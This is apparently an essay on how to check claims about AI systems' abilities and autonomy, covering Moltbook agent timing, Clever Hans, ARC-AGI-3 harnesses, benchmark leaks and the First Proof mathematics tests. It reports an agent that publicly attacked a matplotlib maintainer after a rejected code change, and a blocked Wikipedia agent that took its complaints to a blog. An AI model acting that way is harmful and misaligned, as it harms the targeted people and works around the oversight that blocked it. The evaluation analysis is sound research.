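Li also looked for the first agent to post on each of six viral themes. Four of these agents had scores, three irregular and one ambiguous. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". But if only 15.3% of scored agents are autonomous, four chosen at random would include no autonomous agents 51% of the time (0.847^4). Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after the shutdown, which is consistent with people having pushed them, though a passing fashion could produce a similar drop. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had better evidence, having found that several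 of the most viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

Timing is much more useful for identifying accounts that share a controller. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do this across 877 posts, so a single controller or a group working together is by far the more likely explanation.

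### Agents and their operators

An agent can also follow a person's wishes without being prompted at the time. Owners write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a "programmable persona". An agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may be carrying out detailed instructions that its owner wrote a week earlier.

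In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used graph-drawing library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public timestamps on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack appearing eight hours in. A person could not have kept that up by hand, but an operator could have ordered the attack in a single private message that left no trace on GitHub.

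The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but admitted sending short instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me" and released a personality file that included the line "Don't stand down". In a follow-up on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. To support the last possibility, he cited Li's work as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots, but the 54% figure is the share of scored accounts with uneven timing.

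In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent, for running an unapproved bot. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that the agent filed a complaint about an editor's conduct on its own discussion page, lost access to that page, and turned to a blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a post in which the agent objects to being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own topics. The post's indignation may have been less spontaneous than it seemed, because Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the agent's operator, Bryan Jacobs, told 404 Media he "might have suggested" that it write about its experience.

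His admission, which the reporters got by asking him, is hedged. It covers the writing about Wikipedia, but not necessarily the earlier complaint or the wording of the posts. Still, it shows where the idea for the blog posts probably came from, which analysing their timing could not have done.

### What makes a record convincing

Only a complete record can rule out hidden help, and Shambaugh's covered activity on GitHub but not the operator's messages. The operator had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

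A much fuller record survives from a German-language wiki for software developers, where agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages between May and July 2026. The wiki saved and dated each edit. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) began with 14,591 of these edits, made under 3,103 names. An edit history records what agents wrote but not what they read. The wiki's operator also published its log of 5.2 million requests, which contained 7,254 names, many of which had never saved an edit. Even with the request log, Lütje withdrew an initial conclusion that agents had learned a shared marker from pages they requested, partly because different agents might have behaved alike. Neither log contains the prompts, so outsiders still can't establish what caused the agents to coordinate.

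The agents had filled the wiki with unwanted pages, so its operator wasn't strictly neutral, but the operator had no stake in how capable or independent the agents seemed. IBM did have a stake in what its logs showed, as developers do with most records of AI results today, including the prompts behind OpenAI's mathematical proofs. Outside examiners can keep their own records, and the organisers of FirstProof have published logs.

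IBM could have protected its secrets and still answered Kasparov by giving the arbiter a sealed copy of the log after each game, to be opened after the match. That would have fixed the contents before anyone knew which moves would matter. Developers can now do much the same by publishing a hash of the log, a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone changes even one character of the file. A hash can't prove that the log was genuine to begin with, or that it was the only one. A developer could run a system ten times, hash all ten logs and reveal only the best, so the developer has to promise before the first run to disclose them all.

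Rerunning a system under the same conditions is the best test of whether it needed help. If Deep Blue had chosen the bishop move again with the same program and thinking time, Kasparov would have had little reason to suspect that a grandmaster had intervened. A different move in one rerun would not have proved intervention, because Deep Blue divided its search among hundreds of chips, and small differences in their timing could change the result.

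Language models vary more, because they normally pick their words partly at random. Investigators therefore need to restart the system many times from just before the disputed step, with the same model, instructions and tools. If it takes the step in 30 of 100 restarts, hidden help isn't needed to explain it. If it never does, its true success rate is probably below 3%, and help becomes a more serious possibility. The original run could still have been luck, especially if people picked it out of thousands because it was so unusual. These tests are impossible once the developer has withdrawn the model, so someone has to keep a working copy for as long as the claim is in dispute.

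## Controlled tests that change one condition at a time

Rerunning an AI system under the same conditions shows only how often it succeeds. To learn what its success depends on, an investigator can remove one suspected source of help, keep everything else the same and run the system again. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst used this method in Berlin in 1904 to test Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

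### Clever Hans

Hans's owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for four years with a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to work with fractions, spell words, name the weekday of a given date and identify musical notes. Von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away, so a secret code between them seemed unlikely.

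In September 1904 a group of thirteen people, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for signals that Wilhelm von Osten might be giving his horse, Hans. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands. They saw none, and reported unanimously that nobody was using tricks. They also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people took this to mean that Hans could think.

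Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, began his own tests that autumn. He changed what the questioner knew instead of watching more closely. As *Clever Hans* (Pfungst 1911; German original 1907) explains, he held up a card so that only the horse could see its number, then repeated the test with the questioner knowing the number. Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten had not seen, but tapped 8 when von Osten knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both.

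| Task | Correct when nobody knew the answer | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

Pfungst mixed the two kinds of test, so tiredness or a bad mood can't explain the difference in the horse's results. If the horse could read, he shouldn't have failed only when the people around him didn't know the answer.

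Making sure that nobody present knew the answers was harder than it sounds. Hans got four of fourteen calendar dates right although the questioner didn't know the answers. Pfungst then learned that the horse's keeper had been there and knew those four dates, which were only about a week away. When Pfungst chose more distant dates, the keeper and the horse both failed.

### Finding the signal

Pfungst next worked out that the signal had to come during the tapping, because Hans answered correctly even when the questioner only thought of a number and didn't ask the question.

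Von Osten believed that Hans could hear people's inner speech, and his experiments supported this. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 tests in which von Osten thought he had blocked the sound, and every answer right in 28 tests in which he thought it could get through. But when Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with the sound supposedly blocked. Von Osten had known which result his theory predicted in each test, and had evidently conveyed this to the horse as well.

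To test whether Hans needed to see the questioner, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinkers. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when the questioner stepped into view. He wore the blinkers in both cases, so discomfort didn't explain the difference. In 39 of 108 earlier tests with smaller blinkers, nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would have calculated a success rate of 53% instead of 24% and concluded that Hans didn't need to see the questioner.

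Hans's accuracy also fell with distance. He responded accurately up to three and a half metres from the questioner and gave no correct answers beyond four and a half. Von Osten asked most of the questions in these tests, which he believed were about the horse's hearing.

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans started tapping. When Hans reached the number they expected, they relaxed and raised their heads a little, and he stopped. Pfungst tried to confirm this order with two stopwatches, one for the head and one for the hoof. The results were good for other questioners but mixed for von Osten, whose movements were tiny. In Stumpf's first eight timings of von Osten, Hans seemed to react before von Osten's head moved.

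Pfungst ran a much better test by giving the signal on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and held still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results, so Pfungst's movement determined the answer regardless of the question.

Pfungst then took the horse's place in a laboratory. Twenty-five people, none of whom knew what he was looking for, stood beside him one at a time. Each thought of a number while he tapped with his hand, and he stopped when he saw the signal. All but two made the same kind of head movement, usually of less than a millimetre.

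Von Osten almost certainly didn't know he was giving signals either. He had asked for a scientific investigation and had turned down a theatre's offer of at least 30,000 marks a month. Pfungst had also given Hans the signals before he discovered what they were. An honest person's denial is therefore good evidence that any help was unintentional, but only weak evidence that there was none.

The same thing can easily happen with a chatbot. A mathematician who already knows the answer may ask "are you sure?" only after wrong attempts, and so tell the model when to stop. Blinding prevents this by keeping information from people who could influence the result. Someone who doesn't know the answer can run the session, or the mathematician can fix every reply in advance. Blinding can also keep graders from knowing whose work they are marking, as in FirstProof.

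Hans did have a remarkable ability, though it wasn't arithmetic. He could see movements that a circus manager had missed.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

A more recent controlled comparison concerns an AI model's memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small computer games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The foundation included a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it the first time they saw it.

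The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A total of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the system finished 60% of the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%.

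At first the foundation refused to use special harnesses for its official scores because they can contain a lot of human knowledge about the games. A harness that researchers had built raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The foundation also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

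In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that the official setup was holding back its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an official score of only 7.8%. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

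In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on games that it keeps private. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its provider adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

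| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, so comparing them changes two conditions at once. Within each row of the table, only the harness changes, and the adapter scores at least 35 points higher in all six rows. ARC Prize does not average scores over repeated runs, so the small differences within the adapter column may well be chance, but chance can't explain such a large gap in every row.

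The adapter combines two changes, retained reasoning and compaction, and the table can't separate their effects. Astra still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, when it should have had little private reasoning to retain, so compaction may have mattered more. Two more runs, each with only one feature switched on, would help settle this.

### The wrong comparison

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the 92-point difference reflected both a better model and better memory.

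Many news reports repeated the comparison without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own launch coverage did so, and points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Both models used the standard harness for those scores, so the 55-point improvement, which is still very large, is due to the model. Comparing the two models in the adapter would also be fair, but Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Astra's 99.9% from private ones. ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder, so neither score can be safely converted into the other.

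TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. Astra needed both its own ability and the adapter to score 99.9%. If the harness alone had produced that score, Sol should have come close to it with the same two settings, but it scored 38.3%.

### Is memory a form of help?

OpenAI argues that memory between steps is a normal part of how its models work. It trains them to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT keeps that reasoning during a task. A person playing one of the games also remembers what they were thinking a move ago, and most people wouldn't call that cheating. On this view, the standard harness hides an ability that Astra has in normal use.

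Much of this can be accepted with good reason. Pfungst withheld answers that only the people around Hans knew, whereas the standard harness withholds Astra's own earlier thinking. Restoring that thinking adds no human knowledge of the games, unlike replaying human moves. OpenAI also says the two settings don't target ARC-AGI-3 and are available to any developer.

ARC Prize favors the standard harness because it thinks only a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies. If each company brings its own memory software, a higher score may reflect the software more than the model. Deciding what to write down is also part of the task, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general intelligence should manage it without special support.

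Even a shared interface can favour one company. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface, without features that Anthropic's models already had. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that testers could use general settings available to all users, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but could accept this if testers reported the settings and the cost.

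ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the harness. This is sensible because the standard score is better for measuring progress from one model to the next, while the adapter score is better for judging what a customer can get Astra to do. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December.

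### Scores that changed after publication

Readers can't make a fair comparison if a company changes a score without saying what else it changed. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post from 3 September with later versions. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, while the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% and later rose to 83%.

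OpenAI told Forlini that most such scores vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. The drop of almost ten points looks too large for that variation, but all the FrontierMath figures are consistent with a test of only 41 problems, in which case the drop is four problems.

ARC Prize's table also accounts for the change in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in a draft OpenAI sent journalists to 99.9% in the published version. These figures match the adapter scores at max and high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the better one. Choosing the higher score is selection, although the post discloses that its scores are the maximum at any effort level.

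Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't say how many questions the false-statement test contained. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious, because the model and the test settings often change in the last days before a launch. Some of the revisions helped Anthropic's models, and OpenAI reversed others, so they are weak evidence of deliberate inflation. Chen proposed that companies report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. That would let readers distinguish a correction from a rerun that scored higher by chance.

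### Access and suspected channels

Pfungst could run his tests only because von Osten lent him the horse. After the investigators reported in December 1904, Pfungst lost access to Hans and couldn't repeat some experiments. ARC Prize can use Astra only through OpenAI's servers. It can turn on the settings that OpenAI offers, but it can't read the retained reasoning or see what other software is running there.

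An investigator also needs to know which channels to test. The September group looked for the kinds of signal that circus trainers used, and missed one that nobody had thought of. Switching Astra's memory on and off measures the effect of memory, but can't show whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games. An uplift trial, which compares people who have an AI system with similar people who don't, measures only the difference its organisers chose to create.

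Blinding depends less on identifying the possible sources of help in advance. If nobody present knows the answer, nobody can pass it on, even by a route the investigator has never imagined. Pfungst established that Hans needed help before he had any idea how Hans was getting it. ARC Prize similarly keeps 110 of its 135 games private, but it has to send 55 of the private ones to AI companies' servers to test their models. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, and acknowledges that some may leak anyway.

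## New problems set and run by an examiner

An examiner who writes new problems for each test avoids the gradual leaks that threaten reused ones, such as ARC Prize's private games. A problem is sealed if its author knows the solution but has never published it or shown it to an AI system that could retain it. A model that solves a sealed problem can't have memorised the answer, but a mathematician could still give it hints or pick the best of fifty proofs. To rule out such help, the examiner also has to run the system.

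### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems each July for top school students from around the world. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives the company's score as 35 out of 42. Google DeepMind got the same score, which was the minimum for a student to win a gold medal.

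Google DeepMind arranged for the Olympiad's own coordinators to mark its answers by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs separately and then agree on the scores. It also published the proofs so that others could check the marking, which makes its choice of graders a fairly minor weakness.

Neither set of graders could tell from a proof how the company had obtained it. Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved. OpenAI said its model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as students do, without tools or the internet. It didn't say how many attempts the model made or how it chose among them. Google DeepMind said it had given its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, general hints about Olympiad problems and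 a collection of good solutions to other problems. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a similar version that explores several branches of a proof at once and can combine them before answering. Google DeepMind didn't say how many branches its Olympiad model explored.

The mathematician Terence Tao argued at the time that such details can change what a medal means. He imagined an Olympiad in which students had several days for each problem and all six members of a team could work together. Their leader could steer them away from unpromising ideas, submit only their best solution, and quietly withdraw the team if none looked good. Students who would miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might then win gold. Submitting only the best of six attempts could by itself account for much of the improvement. If each student independently had a one-in-five chance of solving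 a problem, a leader who could recognise a correct solution would have one to submit 74% of the time.

Tao wasn't accusing either company of doing this. He thought nobody could fairly compare a model's 35 points with a student's unless someone other than the competitors had set the conditions.

### Who could see the FrontierMath answers

The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. It consists of several hundred unpublished problems with answers that software can check. When OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, it reported a score of about 25%, while earlier models had scored no more than about 2%. Epoch AI revised its paper at the same time to acknowledge that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

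In January 2025, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problem set, including the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said a contract had prevented the group from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of o3, and conceded that the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise, so Epoch AI planned to test models on a holdout set that OpenAI had never seen. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that month that the group was still developing this set.

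Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The drop from OpenAI's original score is weak evidence that o3 had learned the answers, because a model that had memorised them should also have done well on Epoch AI's test, at least on the problems it had seen. Some people still took the drop as a sign that OpenAI had inflated its score. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power. The two tests also covered different versions of the problem set, and the released o3 wasn't the same model that OpenAI had tested in December.

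*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI still has access to some of the FrontierMath problems and solutions. Newer models have beaten both o3 scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves almost all the problems even in Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added later.

### First Proof's first batch

Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians started First Proof to find out whether AI systems could solve research problems without an expert's help. On 5 February 2026 they published ten questions from their own unfinished papers. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger theorem, and each had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less.

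The organisers also posted their solutions in encrypted form and promised to reveal them on 13 February. This commits an examiner to those solutions, much as publishing a hash commits a developer. Once the examiner releases the key after the deadline, anyone can decrypt the file and confirm that the solutions existed before the entries came in. With a standard cipher, nobody could feasibly find a second key that decrypted the same file into a different readable proof, so the organisers could not change their answers to suit an entry.

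Encryption doesn't protect against earlier leaks. The organisers had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models. They had opted out of having the chats used for training, but Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that Google still kept the chat data for three days and OpenAI for 30. There was also older material online. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that an archived copy of organiser Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for problem 1, and that a proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed. In the organisers' own trials, the models couldn't complete the sketch but did solve problem 9, one of only two problems they got right.

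Participants ran their own systems in this batch. The organisers stated on their website that an AI system should not rely on people for "any mathematical idea or content", but nobody enforced this. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but did not require them.

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it was still training. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After getting feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. The model changed during the week, with an early version solving problems 9 and 10 and later versions solving others. OpenAI conceded that the process was "not as clean as we would like". It published examples of prompts intended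 to simulate what its staff had done, but readers can't tell from these how many hints the model received on a particular problem, as they could from a transcript.

The introduction to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post by Kolda, one of the organisers, called OpenAI's human input "strictly against the rules". This objection to the suggested retries is reasonable, because telling a model which of its ideas to pursue gives it mathematical information. It is weaker for the choice among attempts, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid.

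OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, initially said that six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Within a week, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, OpenAI decided that its proof for problem 2 was wrong and reduced its claim to at least five.

Google DeepMind made a much stronger claim about autonomy. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, say there was "absolutely no human intervention" in generating its solutions. They pasted in the problems unchanged, put the results through a checking prompt they had fixed in advance, and asked no follow-up questions. They emailed the solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, and Abouzaid confirmed receiving them in time. The email shows that Aletheia didn't copy the official solutions after their release, but it can't show what happened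 before it was sent. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* said the organisers' new rules for a second round would verify this kind of autonomy claim.

Aletheia had two versions, and Feng and colleagues admit that they used their own expertise to choose which version's answers counted. Both versions solved problems 2, 9 and 10, so the choice mattered only for problems 5, 7 and 8. Choosing at random for those three would have given an average of 4.5 correct answers instead of six. The researchers also recruited the graders, some of whom had ties to Google. Two of the seven experts who read the solution to problem 8 thought it incomplete.

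OpenAI and DeepMind together appeared to have solved eight of the ten problems, while everyone using public models had solved only three. Scientific American suggested that the companies might have had better models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Nobody could tell which explanation was right without running the companies' systems independently.

### How the organisers ran the second batch

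For the second batch, the organisers set up a foundation and ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians contributed problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with an AI system unless its provider kept no data, and not to work for AI companies from March to September.
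2. Each participating team supplied a program that used only publicly available models. It had to take in all ten problems and return its answers within 24 hours, with no further interaction.
3. The organisers started a fresh cloud machine for each program, copied over the program and the problems, and ran it. They then collected the answers and logs and shut the machine down.
4. Editors replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Thirty specialists refereed the answers, with two or three reading each one.
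5. On 10 June 2026 the organisers published the problems, solutions, referees' reports, program code and logs.

The organisers rated the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed" under these conditions, up from "not verified" in the first batch. The teams couldn't steer a run because the machine accepted incoming connections only from the organisers. They also couldn't pick the best of several proofs, because the program had to return a single answer to each problem. The program could compare drafts internally, but this was part of the system under test, and its code was public.

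The 24-hour limit also made secret human help less plausible. Problem 5 had taken three specialists four to five weeks, so a person who first saw it during the run probably could not have helped much. The limit did less to rule out help on problem 7, which had taken its authors only a few hours.

Some risk of hidden help remained because the programs had to call models on AI companies' servers, where an employee could in principle have read the problems and sent back a solution. Unlike the open steering in the first batch, this would have required deliberate fraud by someone able to tamper with the model's replies. The organisers were also going to publish the logs, so "near-guaranteed" seems about right.

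### Results of the second batch

A proof passed if the editors, after reading the referees' reports, judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. A revision counted as minor if the referees would trust a specialist to fix the error without checking the correction themselves.

| System | Passing proofs out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6, with one blank | $3,186 |
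| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) |

Seven problems were each solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil and Moonshot were harnesses built mainly around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Moonshot, whose developers included Tao, solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil also solved problems 3 and 5. Its proof for problem 5 used a new approach that impressed the referees, and it established a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

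Technical faults probably made two of the scores too low. ProofCouncil left problem 6 blank because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil could plausibly have solved it, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* therefore gave the best system "six or seven" out of ten. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted parts of its run. Letting the teams rerun their systems would have helped, but would also have let them discard bad results.

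Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level problems, absent from training data, with formal grading by mathematicians. But a new problem can still be close to an old one. Richard Schwartz based problem 2 on his published theorem about paper Möbius bands, changing it so that a system couldn't simply quote the result. Three systems passed by adapting his earlier proof. They reused some of his labels, and two didn't cite his paper. Recognising that an old argument applies to a new problem is a real mathematical ability, but crediting these systems with inventing the argument overstates what they did.

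The scores also don't measure what share of all research lemmas the systems could prove, because the test problems were probably harder than a typical collection. The organisers had first tried the candidate problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the ten in the final test. They had also discarded two candidates whose answers followed quickly from existing papers.

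The test did not include the companies' strongest systems. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers turned down offers to test internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about tools they could use, and to let others inspect as much of each system as possible. This was sensible for that purpose, but it left the companies' February claims unresolved. A poor result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June is hardly evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model had needed hints in February.

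Like Epoch AI, First Proof accepted money from companies whose models it might test. It disclosed unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic in its report, and says none of the money pays its editors or directors. The funding still creates a possible conflict of interest, but a donor who hasn't seen the problems can't train a model on them.

### The third batch

In early October 2026, First Proof ran five systems on ten more problems, this time with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the entrants, which again included ProofCouncil and an OpenAI model, now GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic provided Siege, a harness that used Claude Opus 5.5. The other two were MerLean, a harness built on OpenAI models, and Humanize, which used the downloadable model Kimi K3.

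*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine correct answers for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege and none for Humanize. Every problem had at least one correct solution. In its announcement of the results, First Proof (2026) put the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra, so ProofCouncil cost more than fifty times as much for two more correct answers.

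Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong proof could score lower than a blank. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1 from submitting, which is above zero only if p is greater than one half. This discourages bad proofs that waste referees' time, but it also makes the number of correct answers depend partly on how readily a system submits. Siege declined to answer five problems, so its three correct answers came from five attempts. It might have solved another if it had tried them all.

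First Proof says ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each got two more problems right than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, this implies a June score of seven, although the published verdicts show six passes and a blank. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), nine of whose authors worked on UCLA's Moonshot, warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. Those changes also make it hard to tell how much of the increase came from better models. Ten problems are also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from comparable problems, a score of seven would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

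Each batch can serve as a sealed test only once. The developers of the Ansatz system ran it on the third batch after the solutions had come out. They removed the intended answers from its input and used a second language model to compare its results with the published ones. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* acknowledges that this grading compared statements and did not review the proofs. The developers also ran the system themselves, so the test lacked most of the protections the organisers had provided a few weeks earlier.

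### Open problems on a fixed budget

Replacing used problems is slow because a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. An examiner can instead use problems that nobody is known to have solved, which leaves no answer key to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the 652 Erdős problems listed as open in August 2026. They gave five AI models the same harness and a budget of $300 per problem, with no human guidance. The models had to write their solutions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four models solved none.

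The test was partly a response to Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. He complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, often hide what the work cost, and leave it unclear how much mathematicians guided the system or how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with the first three complaints by fixing the problems, budget and harness in advance and reporting every result. They acknowledge that the fourth remains, since an "open" problem may have a solution in a paper that nobody has connected with it.

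Astra's 3% success rate was on problems that Bloom chose partly for their difficulty, with a budget of only $300 per problem. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcements of solutions to open problems, because the company may have spent far more on those, as it did when it set thousands of AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations. To learn what Astra can do with more money, an examiner would have to repeat the test at several budgets, including some very large ones.

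## Tests for answers already in the training data or the literature

Most AI benchmarks reuse public questions, because examiners can't write new ones for every model. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so part of a high score may come from contamination, meaning that the model saw the questions in training. Anyone can search published training data for the questions, but most developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it saw the questions.

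### Matching text

The simplest check is to search for passages that appear in both the test and the training data. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* quotes OpenAI's 2023 version. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character strings from each test question, and discarded the question if any of them appeared in the training data. This catches exact copies but misses translations, and it would also miss a question republished with a name or number changed every 40 characters, because no 50-character string would match. Text matching can also flag a question wrongly, for example when the question quotes a Wikipedia article that was in the training data without the question or its answer.

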